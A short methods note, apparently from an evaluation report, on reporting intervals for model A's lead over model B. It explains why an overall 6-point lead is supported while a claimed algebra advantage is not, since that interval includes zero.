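*Each model answered every item once, and no two items share a source. The intervals use the Bonett–Price method and refer to similar items. They are not adjusted for the ten comparisons between categories. The table includes every category examined. Item-level results are available in a separate file.*

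The table gives whole percentage points because decimals would suggest more precision than 30 or 60 items can provide. It gives intervals for A's lead rather than for each score, so readers don't have to judge the gap from overlapping intervals. Readers can calculate the Wilson interval for a single score from the counts.

The results support this sentence:

"Model A scored 6 percentage points higher than model B on 500 items (95% interval 2 to 10), but the test is too small to show whether model A's lead differs between subjects."

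They don't support this one:

"Model A outperforms model B, especially in algebra, where it leads by 20 points."

A's observed lead of 20 points is correct, and A does outperform B overall. But "especially in algebra" implies that algebra is a relative strength for A, and the interval for that runs from −7 to 37 points, which includes zero.
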